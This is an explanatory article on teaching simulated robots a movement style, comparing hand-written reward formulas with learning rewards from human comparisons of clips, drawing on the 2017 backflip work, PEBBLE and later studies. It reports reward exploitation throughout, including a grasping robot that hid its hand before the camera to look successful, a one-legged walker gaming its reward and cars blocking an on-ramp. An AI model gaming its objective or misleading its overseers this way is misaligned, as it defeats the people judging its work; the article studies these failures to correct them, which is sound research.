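# Teaching robots a preferred style through human feedback, compared with writing the reward by hand

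## Reward functions, style and learning from comparisons

Reinforcement learning trains a machine by trial and error. The machine acts, a rule scores each moment of what it does, and a learning algorithm changes its behaviour to raise the total score. Roboticists train legged robots to walk this way, mostly in simulators, where falls do no damage. A person can write the scoring rule as a formula, or judge short recordings of the robot and have a program fit a formula to those judgements. The choice between these methods matters most when people care how a robot moves (calmly, gracefully, cautiously) as well as whether it reaches its destination.

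### A reward for walking

A simulation of a four-legged robot runs in short steps, tens of them per second. The *state* is the list of numbers that describes the robot at one step: the angle and speed of each joint, the tilt of the body, and its velocity. The *action* is what the robot does next, for instance a set of torques for its motors. The *policy* is the rule that turns states into actions. It is usually a neural network, and it is the part that training changes. The *reward function* gives a number to each state and action.

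The goal of training is to find the policy with the highest expected return, which is the total of these rewards. Later rewards normally count less because each is multiplied by a discount factor γ, slightly below 1, once for every step of delay. With γ = 0.995, a reward 200 steps away counts for about 37% of its full value.

A small hand-specified reward, meaning one whose terms and weights a person writes directly, might look like this:

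reward = speed − a × energy − b × tilt

The designer wants speed. Energy and tilt are penalties, and the weights *a* and *b* set how much speed the robot should give up to avoid them. Now suppose the designer wants the robot to walk calmly. Calm walking is slower and uses less energy, so the obvious change is to raise the energy weight. The table shows how this affects three possible behaviours, with invented averages per step and *b* held at 0.5.

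| Behaviour | Speed | Energy | Tilt | Reward at a = 0.5 | Reward at a = 1.5 | Reward at a = 3 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Brisk trot | 1.0 | 0.6 | 0.2 | 0.60 | 0.00 | −0.90 |
| Slow walk | 0.5 | 0.2 | 0.1 | 0.35 | 0.15 | −0.15 |
| Standing still | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |

The robot trots at the low weight, but at the high weight it earns the highest reward by never moving. The slow walk earns the highest reward only when *a* is between 1.125 and 2.25. The designer cannot work out that range in advance, because it depends on the energy use of gaits the robot has not yet discovered.

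A robot that walks slowly but trembles, or lurches and pauses, can have exactly the same three averages as one that walks calmly. So the designer adds penalties for sudden changes of action, hard footfalls and perhaps head bobbing. Each penalty needs a weight, which shifts the balance among the existing terms. Most of these penalties are also smallest when the robot stands still.

Reward functions used in practice look much like this but are longer. *SSR* (2026), a paper on humanoid robots, gives a weight of 1.0 to matching the commanded velocity, 0.5 to staying upright and 0.4 to holding the body at a target height. It puts −0.12 on the squared change of action from one step to the next and −0.06 on a related measure of smoothness. A separate group of style terms has a weight of 0.2 in training, compared with 1.0 for the locomotion group. A definition of smooth walking doesn't determine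 whether a weight should be −0.12 or −0.2, so somebody has to try values and watch the results.

*Learning Sim-to-Real Humanoid Locomotion in 15 Minutes* (2025) reports that reward functions for humanoid walking have often had 20 or more terms, but that fewer than ten were enough to produce robust and natural movement, with velocity tracking as the main term. A short reward function like this suits anyone who wants a decent default gait. It is less useful for getting one particular gait out of the many decent ones, although hand-written style terms do succeed on some robots.

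*Reward (Mis)design for Autonomous Driving* (2021) reports on eight publications whose authors explained how they designed their rewards. All eight teams wrote a weighted sum and then adjusted it by trial and error until the car drove acceptably. In *The Perils of Trial-and-Error Reward Design*, Booth, Knox and colleagues (2023) surveyed 24 reinforcement learning practitioners and found that 92% had designed their latest reward by trial and error. They also asked 30 experts to write a reward for a simple problem on a small grid, and 53% wrote rewards whose best policy differed markedly from what they intended.

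Booth and colleagues' explanation is that experts tended to rate each situation as good or bad in itself, while the algorithm adds the ratings up. In the paper's test problem, an agent should eat as often as possible but can eat only when it is not thirsty. If the reward for being hungry but not thirsty is at least as high as the reward for being fed, the best plan is to stay at the water and drink for ever. Rewards for style can go wrong in the same way. A calmness bonus of 0.1 per step for keeping still looks harmless, but it adds up to 100 over 1,000 steps.

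Setting the weights of a reward function is hard even when someone else has chosen its terms. In *The Trajectory Alignment Coefficient in Two Acts* (Muslimani, Du and colleagues, 2026), 11 practitioners set the eight weights of Lunar Lander, a standard exercise in which a simulated craft must touch down between two flags. Five of them saw only the total rewards of some example clips. They changed the weights 50 times on average, and craft trained on their final rewards landed on the pad in 20% of trials. The other six also saw a score for how well their weights agreed with an expert's preferences. They averaged 44 changes, and their craft landed on the pad in 63% of trials. The size of the gap is uncertain because the groups were small and both success rates had standard errors of about 0.2, but setting the weights clearly took a lot of work in both groups. Landing on a pad is also an outcome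 that a program can check, unlike calmness.

### Task and style

*Style* here means how a robot performs a task, rather than whether it completes it. *PECAN* (Nemlekar, Ramirez Sanchez and Losey, 2024) gives the example of a self-driving car at a red light. The car's task is to slow down, but it can do so in a gradual or abrupt style, and passengers will disagree about which they want.

Standard advice would keep style out of the reward altogether. Booth and colleagues cite the textbook of Richard Sutton and Andrew Barto, which holds that a reward should communicate what the designer wants done and not how. But if the reward is the only thing the learning algorithm works from, an unstated "how" is simply left to chance. The alternative is to give style a term of its own. Zhou and Dragan (2018), in *Cost Functions for Robot Motion Style*, did this for a robot arm, planning its motion with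 an optimiser instead of training a policy:

total cost = style cost + λ × task cost

A cost is a reward with the sign reversed, and λ sets the balance between the task and style terms. The task term and a set of hard constraints handle reaching the goal without collisions, so the person who trains the style cost only has to judge style, for example by choosing which of two motions looks sadder.

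Recent measurements suggest that a robot can complete a task without doing it in the preferred style. For *A Bird's-Eye View of Iterative Reward Design* (2026), two of the researchers watched trained robots and rated each performance for completion and for naturalness, meaning whether the robot did the task as the rater expected. The two raters agreed more on completion (correlation 0.83) than on naturalness (0.54). On a set of simulated humanoid tasks, 9 of 67 learned policies earned more than three quarters of the benchmark's own reward, and the raters judged all nine unnatural. The researchers then wrote two policies by hand that earned a comparable walking reward, one by hopping while facing backwards and the other by rocking in place. This is reward exploitation, which means scoring highly on a reward function in a way its author did not intend.

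Two raters, both authors, are a small sample, but their ratings suggest that people readily recognize a grotesque walk and are much less sure about finer differences in naturalness. On the humanoids, 70 of 73 naturalness ratings were the lowest possible, and the raters marked all 73 as high-confidence. They were highly confident in only 60% of their ratings on one set of robot-arm tasks and 47% on assistive-care tasks.

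### Why ask for comparisons

The most natural way for a person to teach a robot calm walking is to demonstrate it, but demonstration fails for many robots. In *Deep Reinforcement Learning from Human Preferences*, Christiano, Leike and colleagues (2017) give the example of robots with many joints and a very non-human shape, which no person can steer through the desired movement. Zhou and Dragan had the same difficulty with robot arms that do not resemble human ones. A person could instead score the robot's movements, but Nemlekar and colleagues note that people struggle to put a number on style. For example, someone may be unsure whether a walk is a 6 or a 7 for calmness, or whether they used the same scale for a walk they scored ten minutes earlier.

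Choosing between two recordings avoids both difficulties, because the person only has to recognise the better one. Christiano and colleagues found that people gave consistent comparisons much more easily than consistent scores. They also ran tests in which a program replaced the people and reported the exact reward of each clip. Even then, in the simulated robot tasks, a model trained to predict comparisons worked much better than one trained to predict scores, probably because the rewards varied widely in size.

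*Preference-based reinforcement learning* is reinforcement learning in which such comparisons supply the objective. A *clip* is a short recorded stretch of behaviour. A *query* is one request to the *trainer*, the person giving feedback, and a *label* is the answer. Christiano and colleagues, who used the method to make a simulated one-legged robot do backflips, arranged it as a loop:

1. The robot acts under its current policy, and the computer records what it does.
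2. The trainer watches pairs of clips, each one to two seconds long, and for each pair picks the better clip, declares a tie or answers "can't tell". The last kind of answer drops out of the data.
3. The computer refits a *reward model*, usually a neural network, to all the labels so far, and trains the policy to earn as much predicted reward as it can. The improved policy supplies the next clips.

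The reward model, rather than the trainer, scores the robot's individual steps, millions of times if necessary. This makes the method practical, because training can take hundreds or thousands of hours of robot experience, far more than a person could watch.

People also have to keep giving feedback throughout training. When Christiano and colleagues gathered all the feedback at the start, the reward model captured only part of the goal, and the policy optimised that part. In the video game Pong, one such policy learned to avoid losing points but not to score any, and played endless identical rallies.

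### From labels to a reward

A label is a choice and a reward is a number, so the method needs a formula to connect them. Nearly everyone uses the model that Ralph Bradley and Milton Terry published in 1952 for ranking things by paired comparison. Let R(A) be the sum of the predicted rewards over all the steps of clip A, and R(B) the same for clip B. The predicted probability that the trainer prefers A is

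P(A over B) = exp R(A) / (exp R(A) + exp R(B))

Dividing top and bottom by exp R(A) gives 1 / (1 + exp(R(B) − R(A))), so the probability depends only on the difference between the two sums. In chess ratings, too, the difference between two players' points gives the odds of a win.

The computer fits the reward model by minimising the cross-entropy loss. For one label this is

loss = −[ y × ln P(A over B) + (1 − y) × ln P(B over A) ]

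where y is 1 if the trainer chose A, 0 if the trainer chose B, and ½ for a tie. The total loss adds this up over all labels.

Suppose the current model gives clip A a summed reward of 2 and clip B a sum of 1. Then exp 2 is 7.39 and exp 1 is 2.72, and 7.39 / (7.39 + 2.72) = 0.73, so the model gives a 73% probability that the trainer will choose A. If the trainer does, the loss is −ln 0.73 = 0.31. If the trainer picks B, it is −ln 0.27 = 1.31. The fitting procedure then adjusts the network to reduce the loss. It pushes on the gap between the two sums in proportion to the probability the model gave the clip the trainer did not choose. That probability is 0.27 if the trainer picks A and 0.73 if the trainer picks B, so a surprising choice affects the model more.

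Each label applies to a whole clip, which may contain 15 to 60 steps, and doesn't show which steps made the difference. The model estimates this by finding step rewards whose sums fit many overlapping comparisons at once. If the trainer keeps rejecting clips in which a foot slams down, the model can fit those choices by giving a low reward to the slam the clips share.

The formula also assumes that mistakes become vanishingly rare as the gap grows. But people sometimes press the wrong key even when the choice is obvious. With a gap of 10, one slip adds a loss of about 10, enough to distort the fit. Christiano and colleagues therefore assumed a 10% chance that the trainer answers at random. No answer then has a predicted probability below 5%, which caps the loss from a single label near 3. Muslimani and colleagues replace the loss with one that cannot exceed 2 per comparison. In the driving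 simulator Gran Turismo 7, their reward models captured distinct driving styles better than models fitted with cross-entropy.

### What the labels leave open

Different reward functions can fit the labels perfectly. Adding a constant *c* to the reward of every step raises the sum for each 25-step clip by 25*c*, so the difference between two clips stays the same. Comparisons between clips of equal length therefore cannot determine *c*, however many are collected. With *c* = 0.1, the sums in the example rise from 2 and 1 to 4.5 and 3.5, but the predicted preference remains 0.73 and every loss is unchanged.

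Adding a constant to the learned reward is often harmless. If every training episode lasts equally long, the constant changes every policy's total by the same amount, so the best policy stays the best. But if an episode can end early, such as when the robot falls over, a large positive constant rewards the robot for merely staying up, and a large negative one encourages it to fall early. Both fit the labels equally well. Christiano and colleagues shifted the learned rewards to an average of zero. They also removed early endings from their tasks, chiefly because ending an episode at a fall already reveals part of what the trainer is supposed to teach.

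Doubling every reward keeps the order of all clips but changes the predicted preference in the example from 0.73 to 0.88. Under the Bradley-Terry model, the scale of the rewards therefore reflects how consistently the trainer chooses. Skalse, Farrugia-Roberts and colleagues (2022) conclude in *Invariance in Policy Optimisation and Partial Identifiability in Reward Learning* that a trainer who never errs reveals only the order of the clips, while one who errs in exactly the way the model assumes also reveals how far apart two clips are, through the frequency of the mistakes.

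Skalse and colleagues also prove that noisy comparisons of this kind can determine the reward of every physically possible step. This is consistent with the argument about the constant because their proof allows an unlimited number of labels and clips of any length, including empty ones. Comparing a single step with an empty clip would reveal *c*, but no trainer is asked to make that comparison.

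A few hundred labels leave much more ambiguity about the reward, which is a particular problem for style. Suppose the smoother walk in every pair so far was also the slower one. A reward for smoothness and a reward for slowness then fit the labels equally well, and a policy trained on the second may barely move. New comparisons can distinguish the two rewards if they pair a slow, jerky walk with a quick, smooth one.

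Trainers cannot judge every part of a robot's behavior from video. The energy term in the hand-specified reward is easy to write because the simulator provides every torque, but a trainer watching a clip cannot see torque. Christiano and colleagues dropped the torque penalties from their test tasks for that reason. The omission can be serious on a real robot. *A Bird's-Eye View of Iterative Reward Design* describes a simulated care robot that scored well at scratching a patient's itch but at one point pressed on the arm with more than 3 kilonewtons, a force that would cause severe pain and is hard to judge from a recording.

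### Two kinds of efficiency

The method needs both robot experience and human answers. *Sample efficiency* is how little robot experience, counted in time steps, a method needs to reach a given performance. *Label efficiency* is how few human answers it needs. Learning more from old recordings can save robot time without reducing the number of queries the trainer answers. Choosing better pairs of clips can reduce that number, but it doesn't necessarily make the policy learn faster from a given reward.

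Christiano and colleagues collected feedback on less than 1% of the robot's interactions with its surroundings. They used 700 human labels for each simulated robot task, which would take a person between 35 minutes and an hour at the typical three to five seconds per answer. Nemlekar and colleagues object that such methods may require a user to answer hundreds or thousands of times. The objection is fair for a household robot, whose owner is not paid to give feedback.

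A hand-specified reward needs no labels, but someone still has to choose its weights. Outside a study like the Lunar Lander one, the designer usually has to train a policy to see what a change of weights does, and the discarded runs use experience too. *A Bird's-Eye View of Iterative Reward Design* gives an example of automated reward search with five rounds of ten candidate rewards at a million steps each, or 50 million steps in all. A learning curve for the winning reward alone would show one million of those steps.

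## The simulated backflip of 2017

Before 2017, researchers who taught machines through human comparisons mostly worked on small problems, such as systems with four degrees of freedom. Christiano and colleagues at the AI companies OpenAI and DeepMind combined this approach with deep neural networks and taught a simulated robot to do backflips. In 2025 researchers still treated their design as the standard one to improve on.

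### The robot and the training loop

The robot was the Hopper, a one-legged figure made of a torso, thigh, leg and foot, with a motor at each of its three joints. It moves in only two dimensions, so it cannot fall sideways. Farama Foundation's *Hopper*, a reference page for the simulation, lists the 11 numbers in its state: the height of the torso, four angles and six velocities. The usual task is to hop to the right, and the usual reward is forward speed plus a fixed bonus for every step on which the robot has not fallen, minus a small penalty for large torques. An episode normally ends when the torso tilts too far, which would cut off a backflip halfway. Christiano and colleagues had removed such endings from their tasks, so their Hopper could turn upside down.

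Once training was under way, the robot's practice, the trainer's comparisons of 1.5-second clips and the refitting of the reward model ran in parallel, so the reward kept changing while the policy was learning to maximise it. The researchers therefore used trust region policy optimisation (TRPO), which belongs to a family of learning algorithms that cope well with changing rewards. They also gave the policy a small bonus for varied actions, to keep it exploring.

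The trainer made many of the comparisons early. A quarter of them showed an untrained policy, which moves the joints at random. After that, the rate of queries fell in proportion to 2,000,000 / (T + 2,000,000), where T is the number of steps so far. The trainer answered half as often after two million steps as at the start of this schedule, and a quarter as often after six million. This gave the policy a usable reward quickly and left some labels for movements the robot discovered later.

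The computer trained an ensemble of three reward models, each on a different random resample of the labels, and averaged their predictions to score the robot. Each model allowed for one random answer in ten. To choose which pairs to show, the computer drew ten candidates for every pair it needed and kept those on which the models' predictions varied most.

Suppose the three models give clip A a 90%, a 50% and a 10% chance of being preferred. Whichever clip the trainer picks, the answer will correct at least one model. If all three give 50%, the variance is zero and the trainer is unlikely to see the pair, even though the predictions favor neither clip. Skipping the pair is sensible when both clips show a robot lying still, because an answer would teach little, but less so when the models agree only because they share the same error.

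### Backflips and a one-legged run

The Hopper learned to backflip from 900 queries, which took the trainer less than an hour to answer. It consistently flipped, landed upright and flipped again. According to OpenAI's announcement, *Learning from human preferences* (2017), the robot had about 70 hours of experience, simulated much faster than real time. At 1.5 seconds a clip, the 900 pairs of clips contained at most 45 minutes of footage, about 1% of that experience.

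The 70 hours are hard to convert into time steps, the usual unit of sample efficiency. The clip lengths in the paper imply 10 to 40 steps per second, which would make the total 2.5 to 10 million. Today's standard Hopper runs at 125 steps per second, which would make it about 31 million.

The researchers taught two other behaviours in the same way. The Half-Cheetah, a two-dimensional simulated runner with a front and a back leg, learned from 800 queries to move forward on one leg, again in under an hour. In Enduro, a driving game in which the player normally overtakes other cars, the program learned from about 1,300 queries to keep level with them instead. It did so much of the time, but it made mistakes when the background changed.

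The Half-Cheetah is the closest example of teaching style, because it still had to run forward and only the way it ran changed. A backflip is a new task, and its style is how cleanly the robot takes off, turns and lands.

There was no existing reward for scoring the three behaviours, so Christiano and colleagues described each goal in words, judged the results by eye and published videos as their evidence. They gave the feedback themselves, so the experiment doesn't show that someone unfamiliar with the algorithm could have taught the backflip in an hour.

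It is also unclear how often 900 labels would produce a good backflip. OpenAI later released its feedback interface as open-source software and described it in *Gathering human feedback*. The notes to one copy of the code, *rl-teacher*, include videos of a backflipping Hopper, a ballet-dancing Walker and a tap-dancing Cheetah, with a remark that all of them are cherry-picked. An independent reproduction of the paper, *learning from human preferences*, lists the Enduro behaviour, with labels from a person, among its main milestones, but not the backflip.

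### Eight tasks with a known reward

To measure how much worse a robot does when it learns from labels instead of the reward, the researchers used eight simulated robot tasks that already had a reward and hid it from the learner. The Hopper, the Half-Cheetah, a two-legged Walker and a four-legged Ant each had to travel to the right. The other four tasks used a swimmer, an arm that reaches for a dot, and two pendulums to balance.

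They compared three sources of guidance:

- the task's true reward, as in ordinary reinforcement learning;
- 350, 700 or 1,400 labels from a *synthetic teacher*, a program that answers queries from a known reward function in place of a person;
- 700 labels from people.

With 700 labels, learning from comparisons nearly matched learning from the true reward on all eight tasks, though training was less stable and results varied more between runs. With 1,400 synthetic labels, it did slightly better than the true reward. This is surprising because the synthetic labels were based only on the true reward. Christiano and colleagues suggest that the learned reward was easier to learn from because it gave credit to behavior that usually comes before a high reward. For example, a crouch before a leap earns no reward for forward speed, but it often appears in the same clips as the leap, so the reward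 model may score it well and reward the policy earlier.

Depending on the task, human labels were between half as efficient as synthetic ones and equally efficient, so 700 answers from people were as useful as 350 to 700 answers from a program that made no mistakes. That range is rough because the researchers ran each task only once with human labels, compared with five times for everything else. One contractor's irregular working hours affected the Hopper's learning curve. An author labelled two of the tasks, and contractors who had never seen the algorithm labelled the other six.

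On Ant, the human labels clearly beat the synthetic ones. The contractors were told to prefer a robot that was standing upright, and only then to consider which one was moving faster to the right. The true reward also contained a bonus for being upright, but a less useful one. So the human labels did better partly because a researcher had made a good decision about what to reward and had written it down in English.

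The other instructions were just as definite. For the Hopper, contractors compared how far the middle of the robot had moved to the right and used its height to break near-ties. It is easier to apply a rule like this consistently than to judge whether a backflip looks good.

### Removing parts of the method

The researchers also ran ablation tests, in which they removed or replaced one component of the method at a time and retrained the robots. They did five runs per task, with 700 synthetic labels in each run.

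Collecting every label at the start seriously harmed performance. Leike, Martic and Legg (2017) explain in *Learning through human feedback*, DeepMind's announcement of the same work, that the policy keeps exploring after the feedback stops and reaches situations that no trainer has judged. The reward model has to estimate their value, and if its estimate is too high, the policy learns to seek them out. This caused the endless rallies in Pong.

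Early clips of a Hopper show it toppling and twitching, with perhaps half a backward roll among them. A reward model trained only on these clips could learn that rolling backwards is good, but it would have no examples of a landing, so it could easily reward a flip with a bad one. If a trainer is still watching when the first full rotation ends in a crash, they can mark it down.

But continued feedback corrects only the faults that the trainer can see. OpenAI describes a simulated robot that was supposed to grasp an object but instead placed its hand between the object and the camera. To the trainer, it appeared to be holding the object, so the trainer gave it good labels even though it hadn't grasped anything. The researchers added thick white lines to the scene to make depth easier to judge.

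Replacing clips with single frames also hurt performance badly. A comparison of two frames carries information about only two steps, while a comparison of two clips covers dozens. Christiano and colleagues estimated that they would have needed significantly more comparisons to get the same results from frames. The teacher in these tests was a program that knew the exact reward of each frame, so the drop in performance cannot be due only to a still picture hiding motion from a person.

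The model learned more per query from longer clips, but less per frame. People needed some time to understand even a very short clip, and beyond that, their answering time grew roughly linearly with the clip's length. The researchers chose the shortest clips in this linear range, so that people did not spend most of their time working out what they were seeing.

Choosing queries by disagreement did worse on some tasks than choosing pairs at random. The researchers call this rule a crude approximation. They would have preferred to pick each query by how much its answer was likely to improve the outcome, but left that for later work.

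Others have since changed parts of the method and tested them on the same robot. The 2017 reward model scores each step without any memory of earlier ones. This is a problem for a double backflip, where the reward may depend on how many turns the robot has already made. *Preference Transformer* (2023) describes a reward model that takes earlier steps into account. It taught the Hopper to do double backflips from 300 human queries, while a model without memory failed the same test.

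Kompatscher, Shi and colleagues (2025), in *Interactive Groupwise Comparison for Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, instead showed the trainer all the recorded behaviours on one screen, sorted by similarity, and had the trainer compare whole groups of clips. They obtained a double backflip in 34 minutes from 1,032 preferences. One answer about two groups produces several preferences, so the 1,032 preferences are not comparable with 300 separate queries. For the single backflip, a later method cut the number of queries from 900 to 50.

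### The same backflip from a written formula

Christiano and colleagues wrote in their paper that it was unclear how anyone could hand-engineer a reward for these behaviours. OpenAI's announcement, published the day after DeepMind's, includes a footnote in which its team did so for the backflip. Writing the reward took them two hours. The robot did learn to backflip, but they judged the result "a lot less elegant" than the one trained from comparisons. They printed the code, which amounts to this formula:

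reward = backroll × (1 + 0.3 × height + 0.1 × effort + 0.05 × backslide)

*Backroll* is the speed at which the torso rotates backwards, and *height* is the torso's height. *Effort* is the sum, over the three joints, of the motor's torque times the joint's speed, so it is large when the motors push hard in the direction the joints are already moving. *Backslide* is the speed of backward travel.

Backroll multiplies everything else in the reward, so a robot earns nothing, bonuses included, unless it rotates. At the standing height of 1.25 metres, rolling backwards at 5 radians per second with no effort or backslide earns 5 × 1.375, or about 6.9 per step, and rolling forwards at the same speed loses the same amount.

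But the formula has no term for landing on the foot, a clean take-off or a pause between flips. If the robot lands well, that is because a bad landing would delay the next rotation. The trainer who compared clips could reward a good landing directly, without defining one.

Writing the reward by hand took two hours and labelling took less than one, which favours human feedback only weakly. One team made a single attempt at the formula, and it had little reason to spend longer on it because it was announcing the rival method. The labelling time also excludes the work of building the feedback system, which OpenAI said took under 1,000 lines of code, not counting the learning algorithms. The team itself judged which backflip was more elegant, based on the animations it published side by side. The people who gave the labels had chosen the movement they liked better in 900 comparisons, so they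 were likely to like the result.

The handwritten formula is also easier to reuse. Anyone can copy its few lines and train a backflip with no further human input, whereas a reward model that produced one good policy may fail when someone uses it to train another from scratch.

Language models have also made it quicker to write a formula. *Text2Reward* (2023) includes a backflip reward for the Hopper that a language model produced in a single attempt. The reward's main term is the speed of the foot joint in either direction, which is described in the accompanying comment as a sign of a flip. No term measures the rotation of the torso. Someone still has to train the robot and watch it to find out whether the formula produces a backflip.

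### Scoring both methods on the formula

Gandhi, Oates and colleagues (2019), in *Learning from Observations Using a Single Video Demonstration and Human Feedback*, tested a hand-written backflip reward and human comparisons in the same experiment. They trained one Hopper with TRPO on a hand-coded reward from the 2017 work, and another with Christiano and colleagues' method, which uses human comparisons. They trained a third with the paper's own method, in which a person watches 0.3-second clips of the robot beside a video of a backflip and rates their similarity from 1 to 5. The goal for the comparisons was as many backflips as possible in eight seconds.

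| What guided the training | Human labels | Score on the hand-coded reward | Backflips in 8 seconds |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hand-coded reward | none | 19,860 | 2 |
| Comparisons between clips | 350 | 2,064 | 1 |
| Video with similarity ratings | 350 | 3,365 | 2 |

The robot trained on the hand-coded reward scored almost ten times as high as the one trained on comparisons. But as Gandhi and colleagues acknowledge, the first robot was trained to maximise that score. The robot trained on comparisons never received it, and if its trainer preferred a flip with less effort or a lower jump, it would lose points for doing what the trainer wanted. The video method also had an advantage, because its demonstration was a recording of the hand-coded robot's highest-scoring performance.

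The last column shows how little the score has to do with backflips. Two of the robots completed two flips each, yet one scored nearly six times as much as the other. OpenAI's formula suggests a reason, assuming that Gandhi and colleagues used it on the standard Hopper. (Their eight-second episodes fit, since they equal that robot's usual 1,000 steps.)

Backroll adds up to the same total over any full turn, because a faster turn earns more per step but takes fewer steps. At 125 steps per second the total is 2π × 125, or about 785. The height bonus for a torso at 1.25 metres raises it to 1,080, so two plain flips should earn about 2,160.

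On that assumption, roughly nine tenths of the hand-coded robot's 19,860 points came from something other than turning over at standing height. Extra height cannot explain them, since the robot would have to be almost 40 metres up. The effort term could explain them, and so could rocking. A robot that swings backwards with its motors pushing hard, then returns more gently, gains more points on the backward swing than it loses on the return, so it can score without completing a turn.

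The number of flips is a fairer measure, but the policy trained on comparisons still did worst, with one flip against two. It was trained on only 350 labels, though, while the original backflip used 900. Gandhi and colleagues also report only one result per method, so a difference of one flip could be luck. They did not ask anyone to judge which backflip looked best.

*Learning Acrobatic Flight from Preferences* (Merk, Geles and colleagues, 2025) tested how well a hand-written reward matched its designer's own preferences. The researchers trained a small four-rotor drone to fly continuous vertical loops. Their hand-written reward increased with speed around a target circle and subtracted penalties for leaving the plane of the circle and for jerky commands. The reward's designer then judged 1,000 pairs of clips by preference. Excluding ties, the reward gave a higher score to the clip the designer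 preferred in 561 of 924 pairs, or 60.7%, compared with about 50% expected by chance.

The true agreement may be somewhat higher than that. The computer selected some of the pairs because its reward models disagreed about them, and those pairs were probably harder to judge than average. The experiment also involved only one person and did not test how consistently that person answered. Although the formula was a poor guide to which loops its author preferred, it was good enough to teach the task. Drones trained on it flew the loop in reality, as did drones trained on the designer's labels.

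## A simulated walker trained by written reward and by human choice

Simulated walking has had standard written rewards for years, and learning algorithms can reach the maximum scores on them, so walking is a good test of what human comparisons add. In *PEBBLE*, Lee, Smith and Abbeel (2021) trained a simulated walker on a benchmark's written reward, then trained it again on their own choices between clips.

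### One leg or two

The Walker is a simulated two-legged figure that moves in two dimensions, one of the standard tasks in the DeepMind Control Suite. Its handwritten reward for walking depends on the height and tilt of the torso and on forward speed, and has no term for the legs. Lee and colleagues found that a robot trained on this reward reached the maximum score while walking on only one leg.

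They then trained the Walker from human comparisons alone. After a person compared 200 pairs of one-second clips, it walked on both legs, with a gait they describe as more natural and humanlike. The 200 pairs contain less than seven minutes of footage, and each of their experiments with human trainers took at most an hour of the person's time.

This is good evidence that a top score on a written reward doesn't guarantee an ordinary walk. It is weaker evidence for training on human comparisons. The researchers gave the feedback themselves, and if they had already seen the one-legged walk, they knew what to reject. They showed the difference in videos and in five frames of each robot, but didn't ask outsiders to rate the two walks. A few frames are enough to check whether a robot uses both legs, so that part of the claim is fairly safe. Naturalness involves much more than that, and the researchers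 did not measure it.

### How PEBBLE uses fewer answers

PEBBLE keeps the reward model and the Bradley-Terry formula of the 2017 method. It changes what the robot does before the first query, and what the computer does with old experience:

1. The robot explores for 10,000 steps without any feedback. It earns a reward for novelty, which is the logarithm of the distance between its current state and one of the nearest states in its memory. States unlike anything it has visited earn the most.
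2. The trainer compares pairs of clips, and the computer fits an ensemble of three reward models to the labels.
3. The computer uses the new reward model to recalculate the reward of every step in the robot's memory.
4. The policy learns from old and new experience together. After a while the trainer answers more queries, and steps 2 to 4 repeat.

The exploration makes the first queries useful. Clips of an untrained policy all show similar twitching, so a person can hardly say which shows the better walk. After the robot has explored unfamiliar states, the person can compare a crouch with a lunge, or a fall with a recovery.

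In the benchmark tests, the Walker's trainer was a program that answered a batch of queries every 20,000 steps. With a budget of 1,400 queries in batches of 140, the feedback ended after ten batches, or roughly 200,000 steps. The computer chose the pairs whose predicted preference was closest to 50%, including pairs that the 2017 rule would usually skip because the models agreed. Choosing uncertain pairs worked better than choosing at random on a four-legged robot, but made no difference on the Walker.

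The reuse of old experience saves the most robot time, and it is also the part that can go wrong. TRPO, the algorithm behind the 2017 backflip, learns from a batch of experience and then discards it. Lee and colleagues used soft actor-critic (SAC), which stores every step as a record of the state, the action, the next state and the reward, and returns to these records many times. From them it trains a second network, the critic, to estimate the total future reward of each action. Leaving out a bonus for varied actions, the critic's target is

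target = stored reward + γ × estimated value of the next state

The stored reward comes from whichever reward model was current when the robot took that step. Suppose, with invented numbers, that an early model gave hopping on one leg 0.8 per step because it moved the robot forward, and later labels lowered this to −0.2. With γ = 0.99, endless hopping is worth 80 under the old model and −20 under the new one. If three quarters of the hops in memory still carry the old reward, they average 0.55 per step, so the critic will value hopping at about 55 and the robot will keep hopping even though the trainer has already rejected it.

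Relabelling replaces every stored 0.8 with −0.2. It takes some computing, but no robot time and no human answers. The rest of each record is still accurate, because changing the reward doesn't change what happened when the robot bent its knee. In tests on the four-legged robot with 1,400 queries, relabelling greatly improved performance, and exploring first improved it further.

### What else the method learned

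The researchers taught the four-legged robot to wave a front leg with 200 queries, and a cart to swing a pole with 50. They could choose which leg waved, so the labels did more than encourage lively movement. PEBBLE also cut the number of queries for the Hopper's backflip from 900 to 50. Both teams judged their own backflips by eye, so part of that drop may reflect different standards for a good enough flip.

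The PEBBLE experiments measured performance with a synthetic teacher. With 1,400 labels, PEBBLE matched SAC trained directly on the true reward in three locomotion tasks, including walking with the Walker, over ten runs each. The 2017 method, rebuilt on a newer algorithm called PPO and given more labels, did not match PPO trained on the true reward. Some robot-arm tasks took far more labels, with budgets of 25,000 or 50,000.

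But the true reward for the Walker is the same formula that produced the one-legged walk. The formula doesn't penalize dragging a leg, so a synthetic teacher that scores clips by it doesn't either, and a perfect copy of the reward would have the same gap. The 1,400-label result therefore measures how well PEBBLE recovers a known reward. Only the result from the 200 human labels is evidence of whether PEBBLE can produce a better walk than the formula does.

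### Adding a term for the other leg

An engineer who saw the one-legged walk could add a term to the reward, for instance a penalty on the difference between the share of time each foot carries weight. One foot is often off the ground in a normal walk, so the penalty would have to use an average over a few strides instead of applying to each simulation step. It also wouldn't penalize a robot that hops with both feet together. Still, someone who knows the simulator could add such a term in an afternoon, and Lee and colleagues did not report trying it.

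The usual reply is that the engineer must notice each flaw before fixing it. In *Repairing Reward Functions with Feedback to Mitigate Reward Hacking*, Hatgis-Kessell, Bhamidipaty and Brunskill (2025) conjecture that this kind of trial and error is slow and depends on expertise many people lack.

The reply is only partly convincing, because a trainer who compares clips also has to notice flaws. The trainer can reject a bad gait without writing a formula, as with the backflip, but an engineer who does write one gets a reward term that is easy to reuse.

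Hatgis-Kessell and colleagues combine the two approaches. They keep the written reward and learn a correction from comparisons:

repaired reward = written reward + learned correction

The fitting procedure keeps the correction near zero when the written reward already ranks a pair of behaviours as the trainer does. If the two rankings disagree, the procedure mostly lowers the reward of the rejected behaviour instead of raising that of the preferred one. On the Walker, this should lower the reward for the one-legged gait and leave the terms for speed and posture unchanged.

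The tests covered four problems whose written rewards are easy to exploit. In one, a reward for average traffic speed led automated cars to block a motorway on-ramp so that no other cars could join. The repaired rewards matched or beat rewards learned from scratch on all four problems, usually with far fewer comparisons. The comparison labels were synthetic, and none of the problems involved a legged robot. *Residual Reward Models* (2025) also learns a correction to a written reward, and applies it to robot arms.

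### Accurate reward models that train bad robots

Lee and colleagues present the two-legged walk as an example of human feedback avoiding reward exploitation. The feedback did prevent that particular exploit, but a robot trained from comparisons still maximises a formula, which is now a neural network that nobody can read.

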